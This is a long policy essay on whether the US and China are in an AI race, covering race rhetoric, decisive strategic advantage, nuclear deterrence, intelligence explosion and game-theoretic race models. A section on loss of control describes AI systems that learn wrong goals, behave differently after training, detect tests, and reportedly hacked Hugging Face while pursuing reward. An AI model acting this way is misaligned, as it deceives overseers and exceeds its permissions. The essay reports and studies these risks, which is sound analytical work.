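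In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Several people who had worked in the same research circles then helped design the export controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the idea spread among officials that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a typical later version, warned that a decisive Chinese advantage would make American economic and military dominance "evaporate".

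In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission only advises Congress, but its recommendation meant that an official body had endorsed a view previously held mostly by companies and researchers. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for a race, since by late 1944 it had no German competitor.

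Companies then cited the race to argue for a range of policies they wanted. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that help China lead.

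These companies may be right, whatever their motives, but they disagree about what to do. Anthropic says China is a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology everywhere. If the same race can justify opposite policies, calling the competition a race does little to settle which policy is right.

Transformer has interests of its own. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that influenced the Biden administration's thinking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-authored the research underlying the article, has argued against the race framing since 2018.

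### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could make cooperation look naive and persuade rivals to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the claim that China is racing towards superintelligence a dangerous fiction, promoted almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States.

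Arbel and Tokson describe how this could work. American leaders say they are in a race and invest accordingly. Chinese leaders see the investment as a threat and increase their own, and Americans take the increase as proof that they were right. In the stag hunt above, each speech about winning raises the other side's estimate of *p*. Once the estimate passes one third, a government that preferred caution starts to hurry.

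Talk of a race has already had some effect inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible harm that would not show up in spending figures.

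The main reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. China published its plan to lead the world in AI before race talk took hold in Washington, so American rhetoric cannot have created that ambition. Beijing also seems to respond more to what the United States does than to what Americans say. Chan attributes China's push for self-sufficiency in chips to two rounds of American controls, and Mythos alarmed Beijing as a working model. If Washington stopped talking about a race, China would still be short of chips and worried about American hacking tools.

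This reply is convincing about the rivalry as a whole but less so about AGI. China had industrial and military reasons to want AI regardless of American rhetoric. The belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the other is much more distinctively American, and it helped to produce the chip controls that Beijing then reacted to. Officials used the rhetoric to justify the controls, so the two are hard to separate.

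Chinese scholars have made similar criticisms. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the framing encourages each government to treat the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao is particularly worried about accidents. If an AI system malfunctions and causes damage across a border, a government that already expects an attack may mistake the malfunction for one and have very little time to check.

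Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks the last three American administrations have differed in emphasis but all treated China as America's most important competitor in AI. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's industry more resilient, so he has less reason to want China to copy the American approach. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences takes superintelligence more seriously. He argues in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should come first because people may be unable to understand or control it.

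These scholars work under a government that wants the chip controls lifted and would benefit if Americans stopped thinking of AI as a race. This is a reason to be cautious about their conclusions, just as company profits are a reason for caution in the American case. Xiao's point about accidents still holds, regardless of its source.

The language of competition also appears in China. In September 2026 Zhou Li, writing for a Chinese reading society, described an escalating contest between models in which every major country wants to seize the "commanding heights" of future development. But the contest he describes is about cheap models, electricity and industrial strength, so he could be right about all of it even if China is not in a race to superintelligence.

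## The argument that the United States should race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to race even though he did not think the Chinese government had recognized the importance of AGI yet. He argued that Beijing would make an all-out effort once it understood the stakes, and that a country only months behind by then might never catch up.

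Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they set out the argument more carefully than most of its supporters do. It has four premises:

1. AGI, or AI powerful enough to have the same effects, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
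4. A rival is already racing to AGI or is likely to start.

If all of this is true, the United States should avoid anything that slows its own frontier AI and should try to slow its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked for both in August 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014, meant complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) sets a lower bar, counting China as defeated if the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. Even that would mean forcing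 a nuclear-armed government to give up power or status it would fight to keep.

### Why supporters think the stakes are so high

Company leaders have been the most confident that AGI is close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in three to five years. They have products to sell, but independent researchers also take the possibility seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have moved earlier since. Even 2047 is soon for a defence ministry, because a submarine that the US Navy orders today should still be in service then.

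Supporters also say it matters a great deal which country builds AGI first. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building it before authoritarian states do. Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI".

Aschenbrenner gives the most specific reason for the United States to race. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an obedient robot army would not need their loyalty, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they have ways of finding and correcting their mistakes, and he says he isn't assuming that American values are the right ones.

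The political scientist James Fearon points out a difficulty with this argument in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If AI gave its owner godlike powers, no system of checks would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate two versions of the argument. An American may want the United States to win simply because it is in America's interest, but to persuade someone in Brazil, supporters would have to show that an American victory would be better for the world.

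Aschenbrenner also wanted a long lead for safety reasons. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, which a country only two months ahead would be afraid to do.

### From a better model to military dominance

Most of the argument rests on the claim that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Several other things have to happen before a better model lets a country defeat its rivals.

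| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A lead in models becomes a lead in research | AI can do most research, and rivals cannot quickly copy it |
| Research produces much better weapons | A shortage of ideas is the main limit, rather than testing or materials |
| Designs become working forces | Factories, procurement and training keep up |
| Those forces defeat a nuclear power | They can prevent nearly all retaliation |
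| The advantage lasts | Rivals cannot catch up or sabotage the leader, and the leader controls its own AI |

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to give a country decades of military progress in a few years. Robots would then build more robot factories, which could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the last step as a point after which the leader can preserve or extend its lead indefinitely.

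Hacking could be a quicker route to a military advantage, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would provide a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show whether better technology can defeat a country that has them.

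A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large a lead in AI would have to be. If AI makes military research *s* times faster than normal, and a rival gets the same AI *L* years later and then speeds up equally, the leader will be ahead in weapons technology by about *s* × *L* years of research at the normal pace.

| Lead in AI | Military research 10 times faster | Military research 40 times faster |
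|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 years | 23 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 40 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 80 years |

Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in under a decade, which is a little more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times, the present American lead of about seven months would equal six years of weapons development. That would be very useful in a war, but it is much smaller than the gap of 1991. For seven months to equal 20 years, research would have to speed up about 34-fold. Aschenbrenner usually writes of a lead of one to three years, and says "mere months" could be enough only if AI progress becomes extremely fast.

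### Small leads, stolen models and slow factories

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. If AI improves through a series of numbered levels, a country may need level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15. Supporters of racing seem to imagine instead that AI at some level would defeat everything weaker, including AI just one level below.

The current gap between American and Chinese models is about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the distance between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. An army with GPT-5 would have had some advantages over an army with o1, but hardly enough to conquer it. Eight points might matter more among much stronger models, but supporters of racing need to show that.

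A long lead is also hard to build, because a follower can learn from the leader or steal from it. Security specialists rank AI companies' defences on a five-level scale, on which level-five defences can stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at about level two or three, and doubt that a few months' work could raise them to level four or five.

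Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and fears that China could steal an AI capable of doing AI research. He concludes that the companies must secure their work, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a large lead is unlikely. But China would also need chips to run a stolen model. If it had a sixteenth of America's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. Theft would eliminate the American lead in model quality without giving China an automated workforce as large as America's.

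New weapons also take time to build. Fearon gives the example of an AI that has a brilliant idea for coordinating swarms of drones. Someone must still design the production line, and then thousands of people in the armed forces have to agree on how to organise, supply and use the swarms. They want different things and often keep information to themselves, and better AI does not remove these conflicts. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, agrees that procurement and caution will slow the military use of AI, but expects competition to make the delays intolerable.

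If factories are the main limit, a lead in models may not give the United States the advantage. China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025 and could probably produce more drones. Robots that build other robots might eventually remove the limit, but existing factories would have to make the first generation.

A superintelligence might refuse to help its own country disempower others. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests that this would be a strong safeguard against a decisive advantage. But a government racing to dominate its rivals would have little reason to build an AI that would refuse to help.

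### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Rodriguez, discuss three ways AI might take this ability away: by finding and destroying all of a country's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that command them, or by making missile defence much better.

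Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find the quietest submarines with better sensors, sabotage weapons on the ground with swarms of tiny drones, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. LawAI is unsure whether AI could do this, but points out that if Aschenbrenner is right, the first country to build AGI could soon be the only one with nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

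Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. He gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a minuscule economy. The United States still cannot safely invade it, despite having thousands more nuclear warheads and a vastly stronger army. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

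A disarming attack is so hard because small chances of failure add up across many weapons. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three weapons survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying every weapon, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.96% on each. The attacker could not be confident of its estimate of that rate, because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

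The chances might not be independent, though, because an attack on the command network could disable every weapon at once. That makes hacking a more serious threat than better missiles. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

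He is even more doubtful about missile defence, because the other side can respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably or weapons that do not travel by air. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

Fearon makes a strong case that deterrence would survive a slow or visible change in the balance of power, because a country that sees its deterrent weakening can strengthen it. His case is weaker if a rival completes decades of military research in a year or two. He is also sceptical of trying to define superintelligence, which he says people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to expect deterrence to survive, but no government can be sure that it will.

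### Whether AI could speed up its own development

Supporters of racing have one argument that would answer several objections at once. If AI took over AI research, each generation could build a better successor sooner, and a lead of months could grow into a very large one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes frontier companies as expecting an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

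In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. (This is Alan Chan of GovAI, not Kyle Chan of Brookings.) More chips would mean more automated researchers, so America's larger stock of chips would matter more than its present lead on benchmarks.

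Progress would speed up only if the workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. Economists express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. After full automation, progress would slow down if *r* were below 1, continue at the same rate if it were 1, and speed up if it were higher.

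Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at today's pace.

Other obstacles could easily slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if they have to run larger experiments as models grow, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Training a model can also take three months or more. If that did not change, a seven-month lead would amount to only about two generations of models, though developers can improve a model between training runs.

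In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how close AI is to the point where its progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, but it has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

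At 9% a point, an eight-point lead today would make American AI research about twice as productive as Chinese research (1.09⁸ ≈ 2), if each country used only its own models and the two were otherwise equal. At 15% a point, it would be about three times as productive. In practice Chinese developers also use American models, so the advantage is probably smaller.

AI companies are quickly automating their own work. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as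 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that automated research had probably contributed.

People still decide what to research and whether to train or release a model, which limits how much AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, and a better AI wouldn't shorten it further. Companies expect to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Most of these figures come from the companies, and large amounts of code don't necessarily mean equally large advances in research.

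The gap between American and Chinese models is still about as large as it was at the end of 2025. If automated research were already giving American companies a compounding lead, the gap should be growing steadily. Their internal models, however, may be further ahead than their public ones.

A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible but far from certain. If each of the five steps in the earlier table had a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Supporters of racing can fairly call this a terrifying chance of losing a country's independence. Chan and colleagues also warn that an advantage in one area might be enough, and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace.

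### The case for competing without a finish line

A government can want to lead in AI even if it doubts that AGI will bring world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count this as racing, because the competition has no finish line. Falling behind is also less frightening if the leader cannot dominate the others, because they may catch up later.

American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that argues for American leadership, calls the contest "a marathon, not a sprint". It expects AI to improve missiles and cheap drones, help commanders decide faster and help intelligence agencies find threats. It also hopes AI will greatly raise productivity and bring some manufacturing back to the United States.

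Fearon's analysis supports the military part of this case, though he rejects the larger claim. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI could decide similar wars over limited territory. For instance, AI that improved Chinese targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will usually favour defenders, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal to Taiwan without threatening the survival of the United States or China.

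American Global Strategies also warns that Beijing could offer developing countries a complete set of chips, models and applications, and that these countries would adopt Chinese technical standards and ideas about government along with it. This is plausible for networks and cloud services that a Chinese company continues to run, but less convincing for open-weight models, which foreign companies can run without the Chinese developer.

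American politicians often combine the two cases. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to either. The title of his AI Action Plan refers to winning a race, but the benefits of leadership described in the plan do not depend on reaching AGI first.

The difference between the two cases matters because they support different policies.

| Policy | Race to a decisive advantage | Long competition |
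|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for power plants and data centres | Supports it | Supports it |
| Attracting foreign researchers | Supports it, with strict security checks | Supports it |
| Broad controls on chip sales to China | Supports them | Supports them only where the military risk outweighs the lost sales |
| Keeping models and methods secret | Urgent | Useful for some, but openness helps adoption |
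| Helping ordinary companies and allies use AI | Secondary | Central |
| Dropping safety tests to save a few weeks | Can seem justified | Hard to justify |

American Global Strategies wants narrow export controls and thinks those on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. This position makes sense if winning means having the most customers, but much less sense if the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, because selling chips to China would then help a rival get there first.

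American Global Strategies also wants light regulation, but its argument supports some kinds of deregulation more than others. Permit rules that delay power plants for years would seriously handicap the United States in a contest that lasts decades, but a safety test that delays one model by six weeks would not. The consultancy says foreign governments will choose American AI over Chinese alternatives only if they trust it, so the United States could lose far more customers from a serious accident than from a late release.

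## Whether racing raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

A country could win a race to AGI and still suffer a catastrophe, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm, and they list five ways AI could cause one. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or people could use obedient AI to do so. A country falling behind could start a war to stop the leader. Rapid changes could accumulate until society broke down. People could gradually hand control to AI, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors.

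Critics of racing say hurrying makes all of these more likely. Supporters answer that holding back is no safer if the other side hurries anyway.

### When holding back makes sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first explain that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Racing gives each government a higher score whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

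They then argue that supporters underestimate the danger, and cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes the likely outcome worse without changing anyone's choice, because 1 is still better than 0. Warning governments how bad a race would be is therefore not enough to prevent one.

Next they reduce the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. By their own numbers, though, racing never scores lower than caution. Against a cautious rival, both score 3. Against a racing rival, racing scores 1 and caution scores 0.

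The choice changes once mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Suppose the four scores are 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Restraint is then better whenever the chance that the rival races is below one half. With scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in the same order, and *a* larger than *b*, the threshold is:

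(*a* − *b*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give mutual restraint a final score of 5, because they think cooperation would make AI safer and ease tensions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give it 10 in *The Manhattan Trap*.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival races is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
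| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| More dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| Smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| Example above | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89% |

The last column varies enormously, although the last three rows rank the outcomes in the same order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. Without those numbers, the tables can show that two selfish governments might both hold back, but not how much trust this would take.

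Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that cares only about national survival would race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. They will choose the 10% risk. But American policy can affect the 20%. If American restraint made a Chinese project less than half as likely, holding back would be the safer choice even for such a government.

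### How much safety a racer gives up

A developer can also race to a limited degree, by skipping only some of its safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

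Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures *enmity*, or how much the team hates to lose. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when:

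*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader can't choose a safety level higher than this without tempting the second team to cut corners and overtake. If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces the chance to 50%.

The table shows the model's odd result about information, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams. μ is the highest capability a team can have, so when μ is larger, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

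| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with *e* = 1, μ = 1 | With *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | With *e* = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are nearly equal. In the middle column, where enmity is lower, teams that know their own capability are safer if they also know their rival's, because many discover that the gap is too wide to justify the risk.

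Ignorance isn't available to the United States and China, whose developers publish scores and sell their models to the public. The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety investment, state 1 wins with this probability:

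1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably the better performer finishes first. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. Decisiveness in this sense does not refer to whether the winner can then dominate the world.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety gives a better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are safer when both sides' capabilities are public rather than private, unless the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, which seems to fit the next language model better than a wholly new design for AI.

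In a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a wider gap between competitors raises the risk of catastrophe when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A country that is far behind has little reason to gamble on catching up unless it dreads losing, in which case it may take almost any chance. If enmity between the United States and China is high, a longer American lead could make China more reckless.

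*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. People played an idealised AI race in which unsafe choices carried a personal risk. Their position in the race affected how safely they played, but their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices once position and earlier moves were taken into account. Unsafe play became less common when the maximum personal risk was 90%, but it did not disappear. The players had neither advisers nor voters, so the experiment is better evidence of how competition affects people than of how a government would behave.

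Secrecy looks more harmful in models where the rivals interact repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because its teams choose only once and never bargain.

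### Less safety work and loss of control

Racing could leave safety researchers too little time to work with one generation of AI and learn how to control the next. Suppose they need eight months. If a new generation arrives every year, they have enough time, but if racing doubles the pace, they have only six months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument in general terms, and add that racing developers will assign more of their people and AI systems to improving capabilities, leaving fewer for safety.

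Racing also makes the safety work that developers do finish less useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the capability a developer has reached with the highest capability it can handle safely. Tests can show that a developer is about to pass that limit, but this helps only if the developer is able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of current safety research consists of such tests. A company gains little from running them if it would release its model whatever the results.

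Other protections are political. Parliaments need time to pass laws, and two governments need time to agree on how the loser of a race can be sure it will be safe. Faster AI research does little to speed up either process, and the secrecy of a race makes public debate harder.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot easily see what goal the system has learned. A system with a slightly wrong goal may behave well in training and differently afterwards, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of a reward. Frontier models can often detect when they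 are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

The chance that this ends in catastrophe is very uncertain. A 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues quote concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI, but they argue that supporters of racing have to consider it likely. Losing control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be terrible. Such an AI would also have to be far ahead of every other AI, which probably means that it improved extremely fast. Methods of control that worked a few months earlier might then fail, and there would be no time to invent new ones. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly can worry less about this, but has less reason to race.

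The number of developers matters too, because the least cautious one may decide what happens to everybody. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 40%. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those projects will never have the chips to build anything dangerous, so the number of developers who could make this mistake is much smaller than 72.

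### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a country would then have to get past three dangers to win: its rivals may attack before it finishes, it may lose control of what it builds, and whoever commands the system may seize power at home.

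The military advantage that AI could bring might lead the country that is behind to attack the leader. Amodei has publicly called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American project that could cancel out China's nuclear weapons would look to Beijing like a threat to its survival. China might respond by attacking data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In one war game about an AI race, players who were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

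If Chinese spies can steal the American work, China keeps pace and the United States gains no lasting lead. Good security would prevent the theft but give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult because the project would need so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close for either country to stop and check for safety.

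The first of these has a gap, because a government can have a reason to hurry before its rival recognizes how important AI is, as Aschenbrenner argues. The government would still risk attack if the rival recognized this before it had finished, and speeding up a very large project may alert the rival.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would also be an extraordinary response to work that looks harmless from outside. They think an attack becomes more plausible if one side can see the other's AI improving itself rapidly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips are made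 there.

The third danger is a coup, which would remain possible even if the United States avoided a war and kept control of its AI. A system strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also help its operators seize power at home. Few people would know how it worked, because the project would have been rushed and secret. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race to protect democracy, although a slower project could concentrate power in the same way if nobody prepared for that risk.

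### Nuclear instability

AI could make nuclear war more likely even without enabling a perfect first strike. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to an attack may put them on higher alert and react faster to ambiguous warnings. A race gives governments more reason to fear this and less time to negotiate.

Armed forces may also let AI make more decisions, because a human would take too long. Rendall and colleagues give the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and think a similar system could appeal to weaker states. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people involved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study which found that language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation, but newer models might behave differently.

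Small autonomous drones create a more gradual danger. They could do a great deal of damage without crossing any line that both sides recognise as the start of a nuclear crisis. The country under attack would have to decide for itself when to threaten to escalate.

AI might also reduce the danger. It could help inspectors monitor arms agreements, and it might give leaders calmer advice than frightened officials do. These benefits depend on leaders having good reason to trust the systems, and racing discourages the testing needed to establish that trust.

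### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, less than two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a rival from gaining dominance. He, Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that the great powers should deter one another from building superintelligence. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence first sabotages the project in secret. If this fails, it can launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. Each side expects the other to do this, so neither makes a bid. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, warns that without such a restraint, officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

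Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could gain time but doubt that it would last. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but it does not erase better algorithms or stop chips from improving. A developer would eventually need less hardware for the same result, or could spread the work over many small sites, which might leave no single target worth hitting.

Sabotage may also become harder as companies use AI to repair their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, a government would have only missiles left, and it might fire at the wrong building because it misread where its rival was training a model. One expert's 2022 review found that few cyberattacks had done severe damage, even in wars between countries with strong hacking forces. The review predates models such as Mythos, so it is weak evidence about what cyberattacks could do now.

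Some Chinese developers train their models on American chips in Malaysia, so an American attack on their work could destroy property in a country outside the dispute.

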